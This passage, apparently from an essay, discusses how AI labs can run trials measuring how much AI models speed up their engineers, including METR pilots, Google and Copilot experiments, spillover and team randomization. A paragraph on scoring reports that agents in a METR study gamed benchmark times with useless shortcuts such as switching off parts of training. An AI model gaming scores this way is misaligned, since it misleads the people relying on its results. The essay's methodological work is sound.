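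In a fixed-task experiment the organisers choose the task, so participants cannot withhold tasks they want to do with AI. People can still decline to take part, and the lab pays for hours of work that it may not need. In METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used one of two AI models. This design avoids refusals to work without AI, but it cannot estimate speedup over unaided work.

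Observational studies don't require staff to agree to work without AI, and a lab has better records of its staff's AI use than any outside researcher could get. But those records don't include how long the work would have taken without AI, so somebody has to guess. In a study of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x and treated them as a soft upper bound on the real uplift. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had language models estimate the unaided time for work on OpenAI's Codex repository. It also calls its result an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

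Sometimes an outside event takes the tool away from people who never agreed to a trial. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 19 days in June 2026 when a US export-control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5. It compared 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub with 8,908 developers who had used another model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. Having Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Nobody could refuse to lose access or hold tasks back from the study. But most users moved to Opus 4.8, so the study compares two models rather than work with and without AI. Acceptance was also already above 90% before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for a better model to raise it, and in a sample of the changes, 95% had been merged by the developers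 who wrote them. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure hours worked.

A lab can use questionnaires to survey people who refuse to join a trial. Their answers about speed are unreliable, as the first trial showed, but they could still give a rough idea of how much the trial missed. The lab could ask each engineer which tasks they held back and how long they think those tasks would take with and without AI, then check the same engineer's forecasts against measured times on submitted tasks.

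Finally, evaluations need hardly any staff time because agents attempt the tasks alone. To judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, METR (2026) ran five sets of tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Evaluations are easy to repeat for each new model, but they measure what an agent can do by itself, which may differ from how much faster an engineer works with it. They are also getting weaker. A later METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

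### Engineers out of practice

A lab that fills its AI-free arm still has a problem, because engineers who have worked with agents every day for a year may be slower by hand than they used to be. They may have forgotten how a library works or stopped reading the code closely enough to know where things are.

Suppose a task took an engineer eight hours by hand in 2024, and now takes the same engineer ten hours by hand or four with AI. A trial today would measure a 2.5x speedup, while the gain over 2024 is 2x. The lab would lose the 2.5x speedup if its AI tools vanished. The 2x gain is how much the tools have added, and it is closer to the measure used in lab policies, such as OpenAI's High level, which has a 2024 baseline.

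Lost practice therefore inflates the measured speedup, while withheld tasks shrink it, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. It is unclear how much skill professional engineers have lost. One developer in METR's second trial compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could describe lost skill or only impatience. A lab could check for lost skill by having each participant first work without AI for a week or two and tracking whether their times keep falling relative to their forecasts. If they do, the engineers are regaining speed, and the lab should use only the later times. This would not help with recent hires who learned the job with agents, because they have no earlier speed to regain.

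The forecasts will also be worse, because people who never work without AI will be bad at predicting how long tasks take without it. If the correlation between forecast and actual time fell from 0.6 in the first trial to 0.3, and the correlation between their logarithms did the same, a lab would need about 40% more tasks to get an interval of the same width.

### Whether an employer can insist

METR had to persuade volunteers, but a lab employs its engineers and controls their tools. Employers have restricted AI tools before. Domenic, the participant in METR's first trial who maintains the JavaScript browser project, works on Google's Chrome team, where company policy barred staff from using outside assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code. A lab could go further and switch off model access for a given task. It could also draw tasks from the team's existing work queue instead of asking people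 to nominate them, which would make it much harder for people to hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI.

Requiring people to work without AI can also bias the results. Someone who resents a no-AI assignment may work on it slowly or save it for Friday afternoon, which would raise the no-AI times. A voluntary trial probably understates the speedup, but a compulsory one could overstate it, and the two errors are equally hard to measure.

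OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a long AI-free arm covering whole teams would be very unpopular and perhaps very expensive.

A trial needs much less than that. Suppose 100 tasks in the AI-free arm would each take two hours with AI. At a true speedup of 2x, doing them without AI takes an extra 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. At 5x it takes an extra 800 hours, or twenty weeks. A large lab can spare either amount of time, although the extra hours grow with the speedup.

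A trial can also make less than half of the work AI-free. Many of the refusals METR received were about doing 50% of the work without AI. If the spread of log times is the same in both arms, a trial with 313 tasks, 63 of them without AI, is about as precise as one with 200 tasks split evenly. An engineer would then do one task in five without AI. This takes more tasks in total, but the lab has plenty of tasks and few willing people.

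It is harder to decide whether a lab should require people to work without AI. METR's developers could leave the study, but an employee who says no to a manager takes a risk, and someone assigned several slow no-AI tasks in one month may look like a weak performer. A lab could keep trial results out of performance reviews, let people opt out without giving a reason, and publish how many did. It should also exempt urgent work, such as a security incident or a crashed run that leaves thousands of chips idle. Exemptions have to be decided before a task is randomized, because engineers could otherwise use them to drop no-AI tasks.

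With those protections, requiring a small, short AI-free arm seems justified. The lab's safety obligations may depend on how much AI accelerates its work, and without that arm the evidence rests largely on guesses about how long tasks would take unaided. The requirement is hardest to justify for a task that would take twenty hours unaided and two with AI, because the engineer loses more than two days confirming what everyone already suspects. Capping unaided work at eight hours would help. The analysis would record the unaided time as "at least eight hours", but the trial could not distinguish a 5x speedup from a 10x one on such a task.

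## Giving everyone the same task

In the fixed-task pilot that METR published on November 30, 2026, nobody had to give up AI, which many developers had been reluctant to do in METR's previous trial. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.) People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8x (8 divided by 4.4).

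This model-to-model speedup is how much faster people work with a newer model than with an older one. It doesn't measure how much faster either group was than engineers without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5x as fast at this job as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7x as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8x, Fable 5 would bring them to only 1.4x. Chaining such ratios across several generations of models requires further assumptions. A lab can still use the ratio as a warning sign, because a large jump between two successive models suggests that its engineering is accelerating, whatever its starting speed.

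METR released the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts. The 1.8x estimate also comes from a single task, so the method is more useful to a lab than the number.

When a trial compares two models, rather than a model with unaided work, the organisers can hide which model each person is using, so that enthusiasm for the new one doesn't make people work harder. Some participants will guess from the model's style, so the organisers can ask at the end which model people thought they had. Habit is harder to deal with. An engineer who has spent months with Fable 5 may give Opus 4.6 jobs that are too big for it and then lose time fixing the results, which would make the older model look worse than it was for the people who used it when it was new.

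### Time to reach the same score

A script that has to run faster has no natural finishing line, because someone can usually shave off a little more. The pilot therefore compared how long each group took to reach the same score. Imagine a graph with active hours along the bottom and the score up the side. Each group's progress is a curve that climbs quickly while there are obvious fixes to make and then flattens. Draw a horizontal line at some score s and read off when each curve crosses it. The speedup at that score is

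speedup(s) = T_old(s) ÷ T_new(s)

where T_old(s) is the number of hours the group with the older model needs to reach s, and T_new(s) is the same for the newer model. METR drew the line at the score the Opus 4.6 group had reached after eight hours, so T_old was 8 and T_new was about 4.4.

The following table shows points on two invented curves, for a script that takes 60 minutes to run at the start.

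| Minutes cut from the script | Hours with older model | Hours with newer model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25x |
| 20 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6x |
| 28 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 1.8x |
| 35 | not reached in 8 | 8.0 | more than 1x |

The speedup depends on the target score. Here it rises as the target gets harder, because the newer model helps most with the late, difficult improvements. If the newer model instead found the easy fixes at once and then got stuck where everyone else does, the speedup would fall. In the last row, the older-model group ran out of time, so the trial can only establish that the newer model was faster. A lab should choose its target score before the trial starts and publish both curves in full so that readers can check other targets.

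The same data can show a modest improvement in score and a large speedup. After eight hours, the newer-model group has cut 35 minutes and the older-model group 28, a 25% larger improvement, but the newer-model group reaches the older-model group's final score 1.8 times as fast. The speedup is larger because once scores level off, even a small gain takes many hours.

Flat curves also make the speedup estimate sensitive to small errors in the scores. Suppose the older group's final score of 28 minutes was off by 2 minutes in either direction because of luck in who joined that group. By linear interpolation between the rows, the newer group would reach 26 minutes after about 3.9 hours and 30 minutes after about 5.4 hours. The estimated speedup could then be anywhere from 1.5x to 2.1x.

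People also pace themselves. Someone who has eight hours may spend the first three reading the code and measuring where the time goes, without yet raising their score. METR's method compares one group's final score with the other group's score partway through. People told to stop at 4.4 hours might have got further by then, which would make the true speedup somewhat larger than the measured one. A lab could avoid this by telling participants the target score and stopping the clock when they reach it, though it would then have to record some people as taking "at least eight hours".

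Nobody can do the same task afresh twice, so the trial compares different people, and differences in skill add noise. If people's times on one task vary as much as developers' times varied around their forecasts in METR's first trial, a lab would need about 17 people with each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true speedup of 1.8x, and about 170 with each for 1.2x. At eight hours a person, those trials would take 272 and 2,720 hours of staff time.

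Using two tasks reduces noise. Half the participants do task A with the older model and task B with the newer one, and the other half do the reverse, so each person is their own comparison. Some people should also start with the newer model and some with the older, since people may do worse on the second task of the day because they are tired.

### Hours, clock time or money

METR's pilot used active human time as the denominator. A different denominator can change the result completely, as in this invented example, where two groups reach the same score.

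| To reach the same score | Older model | Newer model | Older ÷ newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active human time | 8 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.8x |
| Clock time | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1x |
| Spending | $1,600 | $2,160 | 0.74x |

The spending row includes labour at $150 an hour, plus $400 of AI usage with the older model and $1,500 with the newer one. The newer model saves the engineer almost half a day of attention, but it runs for hours on its own and costs more. Whether it is an improvement depends on what the lab is short of. Active time is the right measure if engineers are scarce and chips are plentiful, but clock time is better if a team is waiting for one result before it can launch a training run.

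Spending on AI matters more than it used to. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay, up 62% from September. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of a person's time costs $1,200, half as much. List prices may overstate what a lab pays to run its own models, but the lab could have used the same chips to run experiments.

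A fixed-task trial needs a limit on AI usage and computing power, set in advance. Without one, a participant can start fifty agents on the same script, keep the best result, and report twenty minutes of active time. The trial also has to state the limit's unit, because the choice affects the comparison. If the newer model costs twice as much per token (a chunk of text a few characters long), equal token budgets let its users spend twice as much money, while equal dollar budgets give them half as many tokens. A lab that records hours, tokens, chip time and cost for every participant can compute the ratio between groups for each measure afterwards.

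METR has also compared AI with people by spending alone, as The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric*. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the human cost at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Agents that could spend up to $10,000 per run had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on the record they started from by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

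### Why AI working alone does not measure uplift

Tests of agents working alone, like those in the NanoGPT study, may not show how much AI speeds up a lab's engineers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team timed human teams and Claude working alone on the same robot-programming tasks. On the four tasks that everyone completed, a team without Claude took 361 minutes, a team with Claude took 181, and Claude Opus 4.7 alone took under 10. Claude made the human team twice as fast, while Claude alone was almost 38 times as fast as the team without it. Part of that gap may come from a better model, since the human teams did the tasks in an earlier phase. The twofold speedup is also uncertain because there was only one team in each condition.

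An agent can also fail a test and still speed up the people who use it. If it does 60% of a job almost instantly and then gets stuck, it fails, but an engineer who takes over at that point finishes in 40% of the usual time, a speedup of 2.5x. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "no" based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval, but AI could still be giving researchers a large speedup.

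The time allowed also affects whether people or AI score higher. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared AI agents with 61 machine-learning experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at the same seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts with only the best one counting, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are long out of date. But the change in who led is a reason to be careful with any claim that AI beats people at a task unless it comes with a time limit.

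In principle, a person with AI should do at least as well as either one alone, because the person can hand the job to the AI or ignore it. According to The Decoder, METR sketched a curve for people with AI above the curves for people alone and AI alone, but warned that in its earlier work people with AI sometimes did worse than people alone. METR wanted a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, and expected it to be hard to organise.

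### Google's trial with an AI-free arm

Google ran a fixed-task trial in the summer of 2024, when asking engineers to work without AI for an afternoon was still a small request. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) recruited 96 of the company's software engineers. All of them filled in a questionnaire and were trained on the AI tools before the researchers randomly assigned half to work with AI and half without. The AI group used code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting edits in plain English. These features are very different from the agents that engineers now leave running for hours.

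Each engineer started from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and had to build a service that logged messages from a fictional product. The task was complete when all the tests passed. Google's systems timed the work from when an engineer created a workspace for the study to their last action in the code editor, including time in related tools such as code search. This avoids relying on engineers' own reports of their time, though it may miss thinking done away from the screen.

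Engineers with AI were about 21% faster after adjustment for differences such as seniority and daily coding hours. If "21% faster" means 21% less time, the speedup is 1.27x, and if it means 21% more work per hour, it is 1.21x. Paradis and colleagues call their confidence interval large. Under the same assumption about variation as before, an estimate of 1.27x with 48 people in each arm would have an interval of roughly 1.0x to 1.6x. Engineers who code for more hours a day seemed to gain more from AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

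An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, found a 56% gain. Paradis and colleagues point out that its participants came from the freelancing site Upwork and that about half of them earned less than $10,000 a year. The two trials used different tasks and participants and found different effects, so neither figure measures the general effect of AI on programming.

Google's task ended when the code worked, so the researchers could compare finishing times without choosing a target score. This design suits a job with a clear end, such as adding a feature. It doesn't measure how good the result could have become with more time, which is what matters when optimising a training script.

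A lab could add a third group to METR's pilot design that does the task without AI for eight hours. Some reluctant engineers would probably accept a session that short. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a less labor-intensive design, which times people using the latest AI on around 50 set tasks and estimates how long each would take unaided, for example 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. The AI-assisted times would be measured, but the speedup would be only as accurate as the estimates. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours by hand, the calculated speedup would be twice the true one.

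### Choosing a task

A fixed task stops participants from shifting toward work that suits AI, but the organisers can introduce the same bias when they choose the task. If they pick a job that looks impressive with agents, they will measure a large speedup on work that nobody would have done by hand. METR raised this problem about new tasks.

Sampling tasks from real work helps keep them representative. A lab could list every engineering job its teams finished last quarter and draw some at random. For each one, it could restore the code as it was before the job began and ask several engineers from other teams to redo the work. Real jobs rarely come with a scorer, so somebody has to judge the results. Published tasks have scorers but may not predict performance at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.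 None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

Google's engineers wrote a new task that had to resemble their developers' regular work, draw on the full range of their tools, and be short enough for a study. Paradis and colleagues first tried it on eight engineers, four of them with AI, and expected it to take between half an hour and two and a half hours. A lab should do at least this much testing, since a task that everyone finishes in twenty minutes, or that nobody can start, wastes the trial.

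RE-Bench is a convenient source of tasks for a lab. Each task comes with a starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end graphics chips, and a way for participants to check their score as they go. The tasks include making a low-level program for graphics chips run faster, improving a small language model's ability to answer questions, and running an experiment on how performance grows with model size. Anthropic's system cards describe a similar task, in which a model must speed up code that trains a small language model. Both were designed to test AI alone, but a lab can give the same code to engineers and vary which model they use.

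A good task also needs room for improvement. In RE-Bench, 82% of the expert attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution that Wijk and colleagues had prepared. Most people could make progress without running out of things to try, so differences between them could show up in the scores. The current NanoGPT record would be a poor starting point because contributors have already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% takes 16 hours, so a participant with eight hours would gain half a percent, which is probably too little to tell apart from chance. The lab could start people from a much older version of the script if it can stop them and their AI from looking up the later improvements.

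### Scores that hold up

An automatic scorer grades every participant the same way and can record progress minute by minute, which the curves in METR's design require. However, it measures only part of what the lab wants. According to its *Notes*, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. If people with the newer model pass the tests sooner but write code that a colleague would send back, the trial will overstate the speedup. Reviewers who grade the final solutions without knowing which model each participant used would catch some of these problems.

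Even a simple measure such as running time is noisy, because it varies slightly between runs of the same script. Suppose the standard deviation is 2%. A participant who tries ten useless changes, runs each once and keeps the fastest will appear to have gained about 3%. Noise therefore favours a model that produces more attempts per hour, because it gets more chances at this false gain. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in METR's NanoGPT study turned out to be chance. The remedy is to rerun each final solution many times. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a contest to train an image classifier quickly, bases its scores on 200 runs of each solution, which would shrink the 3% in this example to about 0.2%.

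A trial also has to apply the same check to the starting solution and to everything participants submit, because the strictness of the check affects the measured gain. The AI company Prime Intellect set agents to work on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps, where fewer is better. The contest had accepted the starting solution at 3,250 steps, but the solution passed Prime Intellect's own verification only at 3,290. GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234, which is a gain of 56 steps over the stricter starting point but only 16 over the official one.

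Leaked solutions are a particular danger when the trial compares two models, because the newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, which is more likely to include the answer. Wijk and colleagues published the RE-Bench tasks and records of the agents' attempts, and a claimed record of 2,600 steps for the contest Prime Intellect used is public. If Fable 5 reproduces a known trick that Opus 4.6 has to work out, the measured speedup will be larger than the one engineers get on unsolved problems. A lab can avoid most of this by using its own unpublished work, provided it keeps that code out of its training data, and by asking participants not to discuss the task until everyone has finished.

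Some solutions score well by exploiting the scoring method. The agents in METR's NanoGPT study repeatedly tried to improve their times with shortcuts that would be useless in practice, such as switching off parts of training just before the finish. Engineers may notice such tricks and spend time undoing them, and a trial should count that time. Or they may accept a better score without asking where it came from. A lab can test the final scripts on data that participants never saw, and have someone read the code. It should also decide beforehand how to treat solutions that fail these checks. Dropping participants whose AI cheated could bias the comparison, because one model may cheat more often than the other. Giving them the score of their last valid version keeps both groups intact.

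### From one task to a lab's research

Even with a perfect score, a trial on one task measures the speedup on that task only. The confidence interval covers chance differences between people, and would shrink to almost nothing with thousands of participants, but it does not cover differences between tasks. Suppose speedups typically vary between tasks by a factor of about 1.5 (a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale). A perfectly measured 1.8x on one randomly chosen task would then be compatible with an average anywhere from 0.8x to 3.9x. Ten such tasks averaging 1.8x would narrow that range to roughly 1.4x to 2.3x. A lab with 40 willing engineers would learn more about its research from ten tasks with four people each than from one task with 40.

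The assumed factor is a guess, but AI's usefulness does vary a lot across research work. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to serve finished models to users. Success rates for AI alone don't translate into speedups, but a trial that used only monitoring tasks is unlikely to represent all three. A lab could group its work into such categories, pick tasks from each, and weight each category's results by the hours its staff spend on that work.

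Optimisation tasks also have unusually clear goals. Wijk and colleagues note that their tasks are smaller in scope than real research engineering and give quicker feedback. METR went a little beyond such work in its tests of Opus 5.5 by including a set of conceptual arguments alongside its speedrun. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more ambitious attempt, in which agents were given the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, no model could have learned the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, though they knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

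A lab could give the same kind of question to researchers with access to different models. The trial would need expert judges instead of an automatic score, and each participant would need days or weeks, since an eight-hour session leaves little time to find out that a promising idea was wrong.

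## Randomizing people or teams over weeks, and the problem of spillover

Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which of their software developers got GitHub Copilot first. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the three trials, which covered 4,867 developers, and estimated that those who used Copilot finished 26% more tasks a week. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines of code, so the 26% is weak evidence of how much today's agents help.

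The design is still relevant to a lab because randomizing people for months measures what they get done in a whole week, including what they do with the time they save, while randomizing individual tasks measures only the time spent on each task. However, randomizing people gives a much less precise estimate, as all three companies found.

### How the companies assigned Copilot

Microsoft's trial began before ChatGPT existed and had 1,746 developers, about half of whom the company emailed an invitation to sign up for Copilot. It randomized 616 of the developers individually and the other 1,130 by team, with an average of 6.2 people per team. Accenture's trial had 320 developers in Southeast Asia. The company offered Copilot to 61% of them, ran a training session and asked managers to encourage its use. The manufacturer gave all of its 3,054 developers access in autumn 2023 but randomized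 the invitation dates, so some teams had Copilot six weeks before others.

Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers invited to use Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. After two reminder emails in February 2023, take-up rose to 42.5%, but by then developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. Microsoft ended the trial in April, earlier than planned, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed much for only a couple of months.

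Low take-up makes an estimate less precise. Over the trial's first 29 weeks, being offered Copilot raised Microsoft developers' completed tasks by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8 points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side.) To estimate the effect on people who took up the tool, the analyst divides the effect of the offer by the difference in use between the groups, as with engineers who break a no-AI rule. The published figures imply that this difference averaged only about 0.18 over those weeks. Dividing by 0.18 raises the estimate from 3.9% to 22%, but it also raises the standard error to 22 points. Cui and colleagues got a more precise estimate by giving more weight to the weeks when the groups' use differed most.

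| Company | Developers analysed | Extra tasks per week among users | 95% interval | Weight in the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because its early and late teams differed in access for just a few weeks. A lab planning a similar trial should therefore decide how long the gap in access will last before trying to recruit more people.

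The outcome was also noisy. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review. In almost two thirds of the weeks they observed at Microsoft, a developer submitted none. A comparison of developers before and after they took up Copilot, ignoring the random assignment, showed a gain of 6% with a standard error under 2 points. This is far more precise than the randomized estimate, but developers chose when to start, so selection could explain some of the gain.

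### How AI reaches the untreated staff

Randomizing people assumes that one person's AI use has no effect on anyone else's work, which is clearly false in a lab. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways this assumption fails. In contamination, people in the no-AI arm use AI themselves. In spillover, they don't use AI, but it affects them indirectly through colleagues who do.

Suppose a task takes ten hours in a lab where nobody has AI. During a trial, staff with AI finish it in five hours, a speedup of 2x. Staff without AI take 7.7 hours, a speedup of 1.3x, because they use tools that their colleagues built with AI. Comparing the two groups gives a speedup of 1.54x (7.7 ÷ 5), which understates the 2x speedup relative to a lab without AI.

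The trial uses the untreated staff as a stand-in for a lab without AI, so spillover that speeds them up makes the measured speedup too small, and spillover that slows them down makes it too large.

Shared code and tools usually shrink the measured difference between people with AI and people without it. For example, an engineer with AI writes a script that sorts failed training runs by cause, and within days the whole team is using it. This spillover grows as such tools accumulate, from none on the first day to perhaps dozens after two months. Occasionally, shared code widens the difference instead. If the script is a thousand lines that nobody has read closely, a colleague without AI who has to fix it may take longer than if it had never existed.

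The measured speedup also shrinks when people in the AI arm pass AI output to colleagues in the control arm. For example, a control engineer might ask the person at the next desk about an error message, and that person might paste it into a model and read out the answer. The lab's logs would record this as normal use by someone in the AI arm, so it is much harder to detect than a control engineer breaking the rules by using a model directly.

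Review usually has the opposite effect. Staff with AI submit more changes, and untreated staff have to review some of them. If an untreated engineer's reviewing rises from 8 hours to 12 in a 40-hour week, the time left for their own work falls from 32 hours to 28, and their output drops to 0.875x. With treated engineers at 2x, the measured speedup would be 2.3x. If the lab then gave AI to everyone, there would be even more changes to review, and the gain would probably be below 2x.

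Competition for computing power also inflates the result when the trial measures clock time. In this invented case, staff with AI launch so many runs that everyone's wait for chips grows from 10 hours to 16.

| Clock time for one task | Lab with no AI | Untreated staff in the trial | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Waiting for chips | 10 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
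| Total | 20 hours | 26 hours | 21 hours |

The trial measures a speedup of 1.24x (26 ÷ 21). Compared with a lab without AI, though, the staff with AI are slightly slower, at 0.95x. The extra runs may be worth the wait, but task times don't show their value.

A lab with all of these effects can't tell from the trial alone whether its estimate is too high or too low. Spillover can also delay the treated staff. An engineer with AI who depends on a component that an untreated colleague is writing by hand will finish their own part early and then wait, so the trial may understate the gain from giving everyone the tool.

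In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomized access to Microsoft's office assistant among 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months. Regular users spent 31% less time on email, which they could change on their own, but no less time in meetings, which they couldn't. For the median worker, only about 12% of close coworkers had the tool. Workers with more such coworkers did not change their habits much more than others, which suggests that a few extra licences would not have produced larger gains. The trial couldn't test what happens when a whole team has access.

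### Randomizing whole teams

If most spillover happens inside teams, a lab can reduce it by giving everyone on a team the same condition. The steps are simple:

1. Use code-review and chat records to work out who really works with whom, since the organisation chart may be misleading.
2. Group people who share code and reviewers into one unit, even if they report to different managers.
3. Pair units that do similar work and have similar past output.
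4. Flip a coin within each pair to decide which unit gets AI.

The pairing matters because there will be few units. With 20 teams, chance could easily put most of the infrastructure engineers in one arm.

Team randomization costs precision because people on a team resemble each other. They work on the same project, share a manager and lose the same week when a cluster goes down, so a fifth person on the same team adds less information than a person from another team. The usual correction is the design effect:

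design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people per team, and r, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the outcome's total variation that comes from differences between teams. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If individual results have variance σ², the average of m unrelated people has variance σ²/m, and the average of m teammates has that variance multiplied by the design effect. At r = 0, a team gives as much information as m unrelated people. At r = 1, teammates all give the same result, so the design effect is m and the team gives only as much information as one person.

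If a lab randomizes 100 people in teams of five and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 100 people then count as about 56 (100 ÷ 1.8), and the confidence interval is about a third wider than if the lab had randomized them individually. Adding people to the same teams soon helps very little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of teams divided by r, which is 100 for 20 teams and r = 0.2.

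The value 0.2 is an assumption, and I have seen no published figure for research engineers' output.

Before the trial, a lab can use past records to check how much weekly output varies between teams and how much it varies within them. In Dillon and colleagues' data, the firm a person worked for explained about 26% of the variation in how often they used the assistant, against 12% for their own earlier work habits, which suggests that groups can matter a lot. Those figures are for use, not output, and teams within one lab probably differ less than firms do.

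Measuring outcomes by team leaves fewer observations than measuring them by person. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on how AI affects teams' creative decisions, recruited 450 students but put them in 150 teams of three and had experts score each team's submission, so each condition had only 30 observations. That was enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, which is a large effect. A lab with 20 teams would have ten in each arm and could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations between teams.

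Teams in a lab share a codebase and a pool of chips, so randomizing by team does little to solve the compute problem. It also doesn't reduce reluctance, and a whole team has more ways to object than one person.

### Switching teams from week to week

A lab can recover much of the lost precision by switching every team between the two conditions every week or two. Lasting differences between teams then don't affect the estimate, because each team is compared with itself. Twenty teams switching every two weeks for twelve weeks produce 120 team-periods, about 60 in each condition.

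This design's main weakness is carryover, which can bias the result in either direction. Tests and scripts that a team wrote with AI remain available in its next no-AI period, where they speed up the work and shrink the measured effect. Bugs left over from an AI period inflate the measured effect, as they do in task-level trials.

People also move work between periods. Suppose that each two-week period brings 40 hours of work that AI speeds up 3x and 40 hours that it doesn't speed up at all. Without shifting, the 80 hours take 53 with AI, a speedup of 1.5x. If engineers save all the AI-friendly work for the AI period, they do 80 hours of it in 27, and the measured speedup is 3x. Engineers can do this without being dishonest, because it is the sensible way to organise the month.

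The lab can have each team fix its list of work for a period before it learns the condition, and announce the condition only on the first morning. It can also leave the first two days of each ten-day period out of the analysis so that people have time to readjust, though this discards a fifth of the data. Leaving out those days deals with habits but not with code that stays in the repository.

The order of conditions should be random and should sometimes repeat a condition. The lab can then compare no-AI periods that follow an AI period with those that follow another no-AI period. A difference in output indicates carryover and gives a rough idea of its size.

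Switching the whole lab at once would remove most spillover between people, including competition for chips, because everyone would be in the same condition. But each period would then be a single observation, so twelve weeks of two-week periods would yield only six, and one cluster failure or paper deadline could decide the result. The most practical version would probably switch between a newer and an older model, so nobody would have to give up AI. The temporary loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 was an accidental trial of this kind.

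### Staggered access to a new model

When a new model arrives, a lab can randomize the order in which teams get it. Every team eventually gets the model, so people have less reason to refuse, and companies often release tools in stages anyway. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered phased rollouts an underused source of evidence.

With 20 teams, the lab could randomly divide them into four groups of five. The first group gets the new model immediately, and the others get it two, four and six weeks later. For the first six weeks, some teams have the model while others wait. The analysis compares the two only within the same week, because other things in the lab also change as more teams get access. If new chips arrived in week five, for example, comparing early weeks with late ones would attribute any speedup from the chips to the model.

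This loses little precision. The information from a comparison is roughly proportional to the product of the two arms' shares, so the three stages contribute ¼ × ¾, ½ × ½ and ¾ × ¼. Their sum is 83% of what an even split would give over the same six weeks. The manufacturer's trial was imprecise because its gap in access was short and take-up was incomplete, and a lab can do better on both.

Spillover grows as more teams get access, so the untreated teams in week six are a worse stand-in for a lab without the model than those in week one. Teams that know their start date may also put off hard jobs until the new model arrives. Their work is then easier before the switch and harder after it, which shrinks the measured effect. Telling each team its date only a few days ahead limits this.

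Once the last group has access, no comparison group remains, so the lab should consider the trial when setting the length of the rollout.

### Measuring the spillover itself

All the designs so far try to avoid spillover, but a two-stage design measures it. The experimenters first randomly choose which teams will have some members with AI and which will have none. Then they randomly choose which members of the mixed teams get it. This creates three groups, shown here with the hours from the earlier example.

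| Group | Hours per task |
|---|---|
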